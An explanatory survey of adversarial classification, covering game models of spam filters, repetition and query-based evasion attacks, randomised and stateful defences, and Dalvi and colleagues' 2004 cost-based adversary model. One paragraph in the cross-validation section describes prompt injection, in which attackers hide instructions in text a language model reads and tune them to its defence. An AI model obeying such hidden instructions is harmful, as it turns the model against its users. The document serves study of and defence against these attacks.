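# Classification against strategic adversaries: game models and the loss of accuracy after deployment

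## Classifiers, adversaries and the language of games

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and genuine mail, a malware scanner sorts files into harmful and harmless, and a bank's fraud detector sorts card payments into fraudulent and legitimate. In all these uses, some people want the program to misclassify their inputs, and they change what they send once they learn what it blocks. Adversarial classification is the study of this situation. Its main practical problem is that a classifier can do well in testing and then lose accuracy in use, partly because people respond to it.

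Email spam is the standard example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that simple statistical filters were quite successful until spammers learned to insert words typical of genuine mail and to break up telltale words with stray punctuation. Once the filters could detect those tricks, spammers moved on to new ones. Dalvi and colleagues proposed treating the contest as a mathematical game in which the adversary is penalized for changing messages.

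### Training, testing and the cost of errors

The learner is the party that trains and deploys the classifier. To build a spam filter, the learner fits a rule to messages that people have labelled as spam or genuine. One simple method counts how often each word appears in each class. If "refinance" is twenty times as common in spam as in genuine messages, its presence is evidence of spam, while a colleague's surname is evidence that the message is genuine. The filter adds up the evidence from all the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

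A rule can fit its training messages perfectly and still fail on new ones, because it may only have stored them. So the learner sets some labelled messages aside, trains on the rest, and measures the error on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. When labelled data are scarce, the learner can instead use cross-validation, which means cutting the data into, say, ten parts, training ten times with a different part left out each time, and averaging the ten errors on the left-out parts.

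Held-out error predicts future error only under the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. This assumption is that every example, in training and in use, comes independently from one unchanging distribution, a fixed set of probabilities for all possible messages and their labels. If it is true, the held-out messages are a fair sample of tomorrow's mail, and a filter that errs on 2% of a large held-out set should err on about 2% of it. If the assumption is false, the textbook chapter *Generalization* warns, nothing follows about future error without some further assumption. The Stanford MS&E 125 lecture slides *When validation isn't enough* list the related condition that predictions must not affect outcomes. A spammer who notices which messages bounce and rewrites them violates this condition.

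A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. The two errors do different amounts of harm. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) point out that handling genuine mail correctly can be business-critical for an email provider, while missed spam raises processing and storage costs. The threshold for blocking a message depends on how these losses compare. Let *p* be the probability that a message is spam, *F* the loss from a false positive and *N* the loss from a false negative. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from blocking the message and *pN* from delivering it, so the filter should block only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *N*). If losing a genuine message is nine times as bad as delivering a spam message, the threshold is 90%. A spammer can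 then get a message through by lowering the filter's estimate of *p* from 95% to 89%, even though the filter still rates the message as probable spam.

### A game with two filters and two kinds of spam

A mathematical game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which give each player a number for every combination of actions. For example, a learner can run a light or a strict filter, and a spammer can send scams or adverts. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the same pattern as an example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) that shows the value of moving first.

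The light filter lets everything through, so the learner loses 6 if the spammer sends scams and 1 if the spammer sends adverts. The strict filter stops half the scams, which reduces the loss from them to 3, but it stops no adverts. It also blocks some genuine mail, which adds 4 to the learner's loss in both cases. The spammer gains 2 from adverts under either filter. Scams bring in 4 if they all arrive and 2 if half of them do, minus 1 in either case for the extra work. Each cell lists the learner's payoff first.

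| | Spammer sends scams | Spammer sends adverts |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner runs light filter** | −6, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Learner runs strict filter** | −7, 1 | −5, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The spammer's best response is to send scams if the filter is light (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and adverts if it is strict (2 rather than 1). The learner's best response is the light filter, whether the spammer sends scams or adverts.

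Suppose neither player sees the other's choice. The learner runs the light filter, the spammer works this out and sends scams, and the learner gets −6 and the spammer 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Switching alone would lower the learner's payoff to −7 or the spammer's to 2.

Now suppose the learner chooses first and the spammer sees the choice. The light filter will draw scams and leave the learner with −6, while the strict filter will draw adverts and leave it with −5. The learner therefore picks the strict filter, even though it does worse than the light filter against each kind of spam. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first, expecting a follower to see the choice and best-respond. If the spammer leads instead, it commits to scams, the learner answers with the light filter, and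 the learner is back at −6.

The gain from leading depends on the commitment being binding. Once the adverts start to arrive, the learner could save 4 by quietly switching to the light filter, and a spammer who foresees the switch will send scams anyway. Conitzer therefore requires that a Stackelberg leader be unable to back out and that the follower see her choice before he moves.

How well that second requirement fits spam is debatable. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the learner the leader because a spam sender can take the filter into account when writing new mail. But email providers and card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer study simultaneous play instead. The same doubt arises in physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, which discusses systems in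 use at Los Angeles airport and by the US air marshals, notes that a leader may not know how much the attackers have observed.

Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If the learner commits to running the strict filter on slightly more than half of all messages, picked at random, scams earn the spammer slightly less than 2 on average. The spammer therefore switches to adverts, and the learner's payoff rises from −5 to nearly −3. This requires the spammer to know the probabilities but not which filter a given message will meet.

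In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game in the table is not zero-sum, since both players prefer adverts under the light filter to scams under the strict one. Conitzer explains that, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the mixed strategies that are best for a leader to commit to in a two-player zero-sum game are the same ones that appear in Nash equilibria. The choice between the two concepts therefore doesn't matter in such games, and the learner can prepare for the worst case. Many models make the convenient assumption that the game is zero-sum, but a fraudster wants money and has no particular interest in the provider's error rate. Brückner and colleagues object that a learner who plans for the worst case is often too pessimistic about the opponent and may get a worse result than necessary.

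### Adversaries, applicants and the point of attack

The spammer is an adversary, a party that changes inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. An applicant changes their own features to get a favourable decision, but does not necessarily want the classifier to err. Someone who wants a loan might pay off a credit card because the bank's score rewards it. If that also makes them a safer borrower, the bank is right to approve the loan. If they instead move the debt somewhere the bank cannot see, the bank makes a mistake, but only as a by-product of their attempt to get the loan. Researchers study applicants under the name "strategic classification", often as a Stackelberg game in which people best-respond to the institution's rule; *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) is a recent example.

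Adversaries and applicants both face a manipulation cost, which is whatever they give up by changing an input. Part of it is effort or money, but for a spammer much of it is lost sales. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product. Without manipulation costs, the learner would have almost no way to detect spam, because spammers could turn any message into a copy of a genuine one.

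Attackers can also act at different stages. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a trained classifier, from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering training examples. A spammer who misspells "refinance" to get past a filter is using evasion, while one who plants thousands of mislabelled messages in the filter's training data is using poisoning. Evasion alone can reduce the accuracy of a classifier that hasn't changed since training. The distinction is less clear for a filter that is continually retrained on incoming mail because, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) note in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, online retraining gives attackers a way into the training data.

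### Adaptation and ordinary drift

A classifier can lose accuracy even without an opponent. Mail changes with the season, new products and new habits of writing, so a spam filter trained last year would do worse this year even if no spammer had responded to it. Ordinary drift is change in the inputs over time that does not depend on the classifier, while adaptation is change that the deployed classifier causes. Telling them apart requires a counterfactual, namely whether the same change would have happened if the learner had deployed a different filter or none.

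Under this definition, a spammer's deliberate change of templates can count as ordinary drift for a small email provider. Spammers write their templates to get past popular filters, so they may change them in response to a large provider's filter. The small provider then receives the new spam too, although its own filter did not cause the change.

Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses "exogenous" and "endogenous", and its example of exogenous change is population ageing, which would affect a medical prediction model but is not caused by it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses "intrinsic" and "performative". In its notation, the data at step *i* come from a distribution *P*ᵢ, and any drift means that *P*ᵢ₊₁ differs from *P*ᵢ. The drift is performative when *P*ᵢ₊₁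 depends on θᵢ, the model in use at step *i*.

The distinction affects what the learner should do. Refitting on recent data is a sensible remedy for ordinary drift, because the refit does not influence the drift. Under adaptation, the new filter causes the next change. Dalvi and colleagues raised this objection to learning methods built for drift, which let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier.

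Telling the two apart from the incoming data is hard, because both can be present at once and a standard drift detector raises the same alarm for either. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experimental method called CheckerBoard. It divides the range of a feature into bands, gives every input in a band the same arbitrary verdict, and swaps the verdicts after a fixed period. It then tests statistically whether inputs become more or less common depending on the verdict they received. Change that follows the swaps suggests that the classifier is causing it. In simulations where the classifier had no effect on the inputs, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also became less sensitive as the share of inputs given arbitrary verdicts shrank. This makes it hard to use on a spam filter, because the owner would have to deliver some spam and block some genuine mail on purpose.

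### What each kind of evidence can establish

*Beyond Rational Illusion* proves that its game has at least one Stackelberg equilibrium if the possible manipulations and the possible classifiers form closed and bounded sets and the scores, utilities and losses vary continuously. The proof does not establish whether applicants really have such utilities. Proofs of security are scarcer. According to NIST, the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of information-theoretic security proofs that cryptographers often rely on, and many defences are in use because they appear to work.

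Biggio and colleagues' procedure tests a classifier with simulated attacks. The tester specifies a hypothetical attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, derives the best attack for that attacker, and measures the damage. The test can expose a weakness before deployment, but it doesn't measure how often such attackers appear.

With dated records, the learner trains on older data and tests on newer data. The inputs and the decline in accuracy are real, but the measured decline combines the effects of adaptation and ordinary drift. Schmitt (2026) proves a related result, that the risk of deploying an algorithm generally cannot be determined from historical records unless the algorithm's actions varied. Randomised exposure is one way to create that variation.

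Following people as a decision rule changes, or giving different groups different rules, comes closest to observing adaptation directly. The results are hard to generalize, since how loan applicants respond to a published score is weak evidence of how professional spammers respond to a secret filter.

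## Why test accuracy stops holding once someone chooses the inputs

Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker can break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Unusual inputs do not follow the distribution the classifier was trained on, and sending one successful input repeatedly makes the inputs depend on one another. The inputs may also depend on the classifier itself, which makes the other two problems harder to fix.

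### Unusual, repeated and responsive inputs

A classifier learns mostly from typical inputs and can do badly on rare ones. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image-recognition system labelled the picture only "material". Photographs like this hardly affect measured accuracy because they seldom turn up by chance. But an adversary can look for them and send nothing else, so the classifier's accuracy on typical inputs no longer matters.

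Repeating an input breaks independence, even when the input is ordinary. Suppose a spam filter lets through about 2% of spam when messages arrive independently. A spammer who finds out which message got through can send it a million times, and the filter will be wrong every time.

A separate problem arises when the adversary's inputs depend on the classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an adversary who follows a fixed procedure, without regard to the classifier, produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the learner can sample and train on. Goodfellow's example is the distorted text that websites once used to keep out automated programs. The people trying to fool the machine had to move first, and machine learning systems have been able to read such text since 2013. If the adversary's procedure takes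 the classifier into account, however, retraining the classifier changes the inputs, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

Image spam followed this pattern. According to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, spammers began in 2006 to put their text into attached images, which text filters could not read. Filter designers added software to extract the text and signatures to recognize known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by distorting the images at random, and researchers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but whether the filters caused this is debatable, since images also took longer to make and more bandwidth to send.

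Methods for ordinary drift do not cover this case, as Dalvi and colleagues objected. Biggio and colleagues observe that tests for drift usually measure how quickly a classifier recovers after the data change, while a security evaluation is meant to identify the attacks that the learner should counter before deployment.

### Why cross-validation misses all of this

Cross-validation reuses a single set of examples. Suppose a learner has 10,000 labelled messages, and the filters trained during cross-validation get 200 of them wrong when those messages are held out, for an estimated error of 2%. This estimate leaves out tricks that no spammer has tried yet, because they are missing from the 10,000 messages. It counts each of the 200 errors once, however many times a spammer could resend that message. It also leaves out senders' reactions to the filters, because the learner collected all the messages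 before training the filters. Collecting another million messages in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would not correct any of these omissions.

Adding simulated attacks to the test helps only if the attacks take the defence into account. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises much academic work on prompt injection for using attacks that ignore the defence. It warns that such attacks give only a baseline, because a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will tune the attack to it.

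### The repetition attack

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates how much damage an adversary can do through repetition alone. The adversary needs no technical skill. They submit ordinary inputs one at a time until the classifier gets one wrong, then resubmit that input on every remaining attempt.

Let *r* be the classifier's ordinary error rate and *m* the number of attempts. The search takes 1/*r* attempts on average, and every attempt after that is an error. The error rate under attack is therefore

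(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*.

Goodfellow applies this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. A classifier with 98% test accuracy has an error rate of *r* = 0.02. If the adversary submits *m* = 10,000 inputs, it finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%.

Better training makes little difference at first. If the learner cuts *r* from 2% to 0.1%, the search takes 1/*r* = 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts, and the error rate under attack is still 90%. To hold that rate to 5%, the learner must make the search last about 9,500 attempts, which means cutting *r* to about 0.01%.

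This target is still too lenient because the formula uses the average search length. Some adversaries find a mistake early and have thousands of attempts left, while others never find one. When we average over all possible search lengths, a classifier with *r* = 0.0001 has an error rate under attack of about 37%, and reducing that rate to 5% requires an *r* of about 0.00001.

For any *r* above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Goodfellow thinks that in many tasks even the best possible classifier would have an error rate well above 0.0001, because some inputs are ambiguous. If so, no classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input (a deterministic classifier) could be reasonably secure in those tasks.

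The calculation assumes that the adversary benefits from any mistake. A spammer gains only from false negatives, so for a spam filter *r* should be the share of spam that gets through. An adversary who wants one particular wrong answer out of *k* classes has a harder search, because *r* falls to roughly *r*/*k*. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a class, Goodfellow concludes that the attack is not very effective even against an undefended system.

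### Randomising the verdict

A learner might add randomness to stop an adversary from repeating a message that got through. A fixed randomised classifier gives each verdict with a probability that does not change over time. A message that gets through once may then fail the next time, so the adversary has to estimate how often each message succeeds and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the classifier gets any input wrong more than half the time, the adversary can keep using that input. By Goodfellow's reasoning, randomisation can at best reduce the long-run error rate under attack from 100% to 50%, unless the ordinary error rate is zero.

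That figure is the share of attempts that succeed, but some adversaries need only one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomisation then puts the defender at a disadvantage. If a randomised classifier is right about an input with probability *p*, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. A malicious file that the classifier catches 90% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. A deterministic classifier with the same average accuracy misses 10% of files every time, but resending the other 90% doesn't help the adversary.

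Lucas and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The defence did worse against repeated attempts when it used fresh noise for every query than when it always used the same noise. They also removed the randomness from three published defences and attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Two lost little or no accuracy. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when it cycled through three patterns.

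Randomness can still slow down an adversary who probes the classifier to learn how its scores respond to small changes. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) studies a defence that makes those scores noisy. On three sample pictures, the adversary could track the true values closely by averaging 100 noisy readings, but averaging 20 left large errors. A mixed strategy may also be the learner's best choice at equilibrium, but randomness does not stop an adversary from resending an input that usually fools the classifier.

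### Storing past inputs

Goodfellow's alternative, which he calls the memorization defence, is a classifier that changes with use. It stores every input it receives and refuses to classify the same input twice, so an adversary can exploit each mistake only once. An adversary who keeps sending new examples gets the ordinary error rate, and one who resends old examples gets refusals. The error rate under attack is therefore at most *r*, or 2% in the CIFAR-10 example, compared with nearly 100% for the deterministic classifier and at least 50% for the randomised one. In this toy case, the memorization defence is very simple but does better than every fixed classifier.

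The result assumes that a refusal doesn't count as an error. This is reasonable for a spam filter, which can treat refused messages as spam. A classifier that has to answer could choose a class at random for every repeated input. An adversary who wants one particular class out of *k* would then succeed on 1/*k* of the repeats.

Goodfellow calls the defence impractical for real use, and email illustrates its drawbacks. If two people receive the same genuine message and both their mail programs query the filter, the filter refuses the second query, so a newsletter would reach only its first subscriber. A spammer could change a few characters to make a stored message count as new. The learner could also refuse near-copies, but that would block more genuine mail.

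The defence fails if the adversary has a copy of the model, because they can search for 10,000 different mistakes offline and then send each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hopes that a more sophisticated classifier could update itself unpredictably enough to make a stolen copy go out of date quickly.

### Fewer errors or a changing classifier

Gilmer and colleagues instead advise reducing ordinary errors first. They mainly criticise the large body of work on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to the pixels. Many of these defences raise the error rate on unmodified images, which helps an adversary who submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues argue that, without evidence to the contrary, a learner should assume that a higher test error makes a system less secure.

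They support this with very simple attacks. To attack a leading hardened classifier of handwritten digits, they drew a line at a random angle across each digit. The median number of queries needed to find an error was six. They also collected pictures from Twitter that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs. The people who posted them presumably had no special expertise in machine learning, and some of the pictures were unstaged photographs of ordinary objects such as a traffic cone.

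Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, dissents from this part in a separate subsection. He thinks a classifier's security also depends on whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models. In a 2019 essay, he adds that a lower *r* only makes the search longer. When *r* falls from 2% to 1%, the adversary needs 100 attempts instead of 50, and the error rate under attack falls from 99.5% to 99%. One result in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues supports him. On an artificial dataset, a powerful adversary could reliably find errors even in a model with a test error below one in a hundred million.

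Which advice is better depends largely on how many attempts the adversary gets. If the ordinary error rate is *r*, the chance of finding at least one mistake in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰, or about 18% when *r* is 2% and 10% when it is 1%. Halving the error rate therefore nearly halves the risk, as Gilmer and colleagues would expect. With 10,000 attempts, the adversary is almost certain to find a mistake at either error rate, and the learner has to stop the adversary from reusing it.

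A learner who considers a hardened model also needs to know how common attacks will be. Goodfellow compares an undefended image classifier with a hardened one that is less accurate on ordinary pictures. The hardened model makes fewer errors overall only if at least about 7.1% of the inputs are adversarial. He takes the share of adversarial inputs as given, although he notes that adversaries may attack a more vulnerable model more often.

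### When repetition is impractical

An attacker can rely on repeated attempts only if each one takes little effort and carries little risk. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. The intruder must make each attempt in person, and a guard may arrest anyone the system rejects, so a low error rate is a deterrent. It deters less if the intruder can buy the same system, test glasses on it at home and arrive with a pair that works.

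A detector of faked images is in a much worse position. A propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and lose nothing when it catches one. They need only one fake to pass, and the detector's approval then makes that fake more believable.

The learner can sometimes limit an adversary's attempts or penalize them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture. Goodfellow recommends limiting the number of queries, since legitimate users often need only a few, while an adversary searching for a mistake needs about 1/*r*. The limit has to apply to each person, not just each account, because with *r* at 2% and ten queries per account, an adversary needs only about five accounts to find a mistake.

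### Later tests of defences that change in use

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a more practical version of the memorising defence. Their system stores each account's recent queries and cancels the account if any new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 stored pictures most similar to it. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures.

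In tests on CIFAR-10, the detection system faced two standard attacks that submit many slight variations of a picture. Both attacks still succeeded every time. One needed an average of about 14,700 queries and set off 288 detections, while the other needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. An adversary would therefore have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one misclassified picture. The system offers no protection against an adversary who prepares the picture offline with a substitute model, because that adversary sends no suspicious queries to detect.

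Later attacks removed most of this advantage. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested the same system and three others that store past queries. Existing attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best of these systems. The researchers then adapted the attacks to such defences, and the best adapted versions succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, on several datasets and with a practical number of queries.

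Stricter matching can produce more false positives. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of stateful defenses and analyse the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) warns that similarity-based systems may flag successive stills from a security camera as an attack, because the images are nearly identical even though they are harmless. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false positives and the weakness against adaptive attackers to comparing queries one pair at a time.

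Another approach is to keep replacing the model. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) deploys a pool of slightly different models and swaps in a new pool after a set number of queries, so that an input that fools one pool may not fool the next. The paper reports better results than earlier defences against four attacks on two image datasets. In malware detection, however, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) reports high rates of evasion against several such "moving target" defences on Android and Windows software, even though the simulated attackers did not know that the target was changing. One reason is that different models often make the same mistakes, so an adversary can build several substitute models, look for a file that fools most of them, and expect it to fool the next model in the rotation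 too.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that adjust either the input or the model each time they classify a picture. None significantly improved on good fixed models. Four weakened the underlying model, and the nine took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify a picture. This is only indirect evidence about Goodfellow's proposal, because six of the nine make the same adjustment whenever they receive the same picture, so an adversary who found a mistake could still exploit it again.

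These results support Goodfellow's criticism of fixed classifiers more than his proposed remedy. He did not expect a changing classifier to be enough, and suggested combining it with refusals, limits on access and requests for human labels on suspicious inputs. Continual change also carries risks. Some models update themselves on unlabelled inputs after deployment, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes how an adversary can manipulate some inputs in a batch to change how the model classifies others. Goodfellow also notes that training updates often ruin a model even without an adversary, which is why learners usually test a model once and then freeze it.

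## The 2004 model of an adversary who pays to change inputs

Dalvi and colleagues modelled an adversary who rewrites each message and pays for every change, whereas an adversary who resends one successful message pays only for the attempts. In their game, the learner starts with an ordinary spam filter, the adversary finds the lowest-cost changes that get messages past it, and the learner then works out the best filter against the rewritten messages.

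### What each side gains and pays

An input is a list of *n* features, for example whether each word in a dictionary appears in a message. Spam and genuine mail each have their own fixed distribution. The adversary can rewrite spam, and genuine mail stays unchanged.

The learner's payoff from a message is the utility of its verdict minus a cost *V*ᵢ for each feature *i* it measures. The utility is positive for a correct verdict and negative for a false positive or a false negative. The measurement costs are negligible for a spam filter, but Dalvi and colleagues note that measuring features in counter-terrorism can take many staff and expensive equipment. A feature is worth measuring only if it raises the learner's average utility by more than *V*ᵢ. Its value depends on which other features the learner measures, so finding the best set could mean trying a huge number of combinations. In practice,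 the learner can add features one at a time, choosing the most useful at each step.

The adversary's payoff also starts with a utility, which is positive if spam gets through and typically negative if the filter catches it. Each feature *i* that the adversary changes reduces the payoff by a manipulation cost *W*ᵢ, and the total cost of a rewrite is the sum of these. Success is worth the difference in utility between getting through and getting caught. If a delivered message earns the spammer 4 and a blocked one loses 2, success is worth 6.

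Each player tries to maximise its average payoff over all messages. The game is not zero-sum, because what the spammer spends on rewriting does not go to the learner. Each player knows all of the other's utilities and costs, and the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works.

### Naive Bayes and log-odds

The original filter uses naive Bayes, a form of the word-counting method described earlier. It is "naive" because it treats features as independent within each class. It estimates how common a message is among spam by multiplying the frequencies of the message's features in spam. Real words are not independent, since "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together, but the assumption lets the learner count words one at a time.

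The filter compares the probability that a message *x* is spam with the probability that it is genuine. The ratio of the two is the odds of spam, and taking its natural logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

ln [*P*(spam | *x*) / *P*(genuine | *x*)] = ln [*P*(spam) / *P*(genuine)] + Σᵢ ln [*P*(*x*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*x*ᵢ | genuine)].

The left side is the message's log-odds. On the right, the first term reflects how common spam is overall, and each feature adds or subtracts its own amount. Suppose that "refinance" appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail. Its presence adds ln 20, or about 3.0, and its absence subtracts about 0.02, so deleting the word lowers the log-odds by about 3.0.

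The blocking threshold derived earlier, expressed as odds, is *F*/*N*, the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. The 90% threshold in the earlier example corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of ln 9 (about 2.2). A message with log-odds of 5.2 is over the threshold by 3.0, so the spammer has to lower its log-odds by at least that much.

### The cheapest disguise

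The adversary does not change a message that the filter would already deliver. Otherwise, it looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the log-odds down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than success is worth. Changing features that the learner does not measure would not help.

Suppose the message with log-odds of 5.2 allows three changes. Change A deletes "refinance", which has a high cost because the spammer is selling refinancing. Changes B and C alter less important words.

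| Change | Reduction in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5 |
| B | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 |

Change A alone is enough, at a cost of 5. Neither B nor C is enough alone, but together they remove 3.5 at a cost of 4, so the spammer prefers them. If success is worth 6, the spammer makes both changes and has a net gain of 2. If success is worth only 3, the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

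Models of applicants still use this decision rule. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), people change their features only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

Choosing the changes is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Here the items are the changes the spammer skips, and the value of each is the cost saved by skipping it. All three changes together would remove 6.5, and the spammer needs to remove only 3.0, so the weight limit for skipped changes is 3.5. Skipping A saves 5, while skipping both B and C saves 4, so the spammer skips A.

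Simple rules, such as starting with the change that removes the most log-odds per unit of cost, do not always find the best set. If A cost 3.5 instead of 5, A alone would be the lowest-cost solution. But B would still have the best ratio, and a spammer who began with B would need C as well, for a total of 4. Checking every combination always works but soon becomes impractical, since 50 possible changes have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case exactly in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

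Dalvi and colleagues get around this with dynamic programming, a technique that solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. They round the log-odds to whole steps, which could be 0.5 each in this example. Let *M*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of removing at least *w* using only the first *i* changes. The spammer either skips change *i* or makes it, so

*M*(*i*, *w*) = the smaller of *M*(*i* − 1, *w*) and *c*ᵢ + *M*(*i* − 1, *w* − *r*ᵢ),

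where *c*ᵢ is the cost of change *i* and *r*ᵢ is the reduction it brings. The cost is zero once there is nothing left to remove, and infinite if there is something left to remove but no changes to do it with. Filling in the values row by row gives this table:

| Changes available | Remove 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
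| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right entry is the answer, a minimum cost of 4. Without C, removing 3.0 costs the spammer 5. With C, the spammer pays 2 and still has to remove 1.5, which costs another 2, as the row above shows.

With 50 possible changes and a gap of 300 steps, the table has 15,000 entries. Smaller steps make the answer more precise but the table larger. The spammer can also rule out some messages without a table. In the example, B has the best ratio, at 1.0 per unit of cost. If success were worth 2, spending less than that would remove less than 2.0, too little to close the gap, so no disguise would be worthwhile.

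When every change costs the same, none of this is necessary. The spammer just makes the changes with the largest reductions first.

### The learner's reply

Because the learner knows the adversary's costs and utilities, it can work out what will happen to every spam message. The overall share of spam stays the same, and so does the distribution of genuine mail. Only the distribution of spam changes. After the adversary has acted, the probability of seeing a message *x*′ among spam is

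*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* that the adversary would send as *x*′.

The sum includes *x*′ itself if the adversary would leave it unchanged, either because the original filter delivers it or because disguising it costs too much. The learner then replaces the old probability with this one and blocks *x*′ if the new odds of spam exceed the threshold.

Suppose that success is worth 6 and a large batch of mail contains equal numbers of spam and genuine messages. The invented figures below show how often four versions of the example message appear in the batch.

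| Version | Genuine copies | Spam copies before disguise | Odds of spam before disguise | Spam copies after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 180 | 180 to 1 | 0 |
| With B | 5 | 122 | 24 to 1 | 0 |
| With C | 2 | 80 | 40 to 1 | 0 |
| With B and C | 10 | 54 | 5.4 to 1 | 436 |

The original filter blocks the first three versions and delivers the fourth. The spammer therefore turns the first three into the fourth, at a cost of 4 for the original version and 2 for each of the others. All 436 spam copies would now get past the original filter. The learner then calculates odds of about 44 to 1 that the fourth version is spam and blocks it, including ten genuine copies. It delivers the other three versions because it expects only genuine senders to use them, which recovers eight genuine messages that the original filter blocked.

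The classifier's reply can therefore reduce false positives as well as false negatives. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues saw this in their spam tests and gave the same explanation in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018). If a spammer is unlikely to send a message undisguised, a genuine message that resembles undisguised spam is less suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues also found fewer false positives in most of their simulated attacks.

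The sum is hard to compute because the learner cannot check every possible spam message to see whether its cheapest disguise is *x*′. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search with a theorem about partial disguises. Suppose that the cheapest way to disguise a message is to make changes B and C. The theorem implies that a version that already includes B has the same cheapest disguise. If that version had a cheaper one, the spammer could make change B to the original and then move to that disguise for less than the cost of B and C together, which contradicts the assumption that B and C were cheapest.

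The learner can therefore start from *x*′ and undo one change at a time, noting which of the resulting messages the adversary would turn into *x*′. Any other message that the adversary would turn into *x*′ must differ from it by a combination of the changes on that list. Often the learner can stop early. In the table, undoing B or C gives versions with 80 and 122 spam copies. With the 54 copies that needed no disguise, the total is 256, or about 26 spam copies for each genuine one. That is already enough to block the message.

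### Why they did not compute an equilibrium

The two strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium. The learner's new filter is a best response to the adversary's disguises, which were a best response to the old filter. In the example, a spammer who learned about the new filter would go back to sending the original message, which now gets through without any changes.

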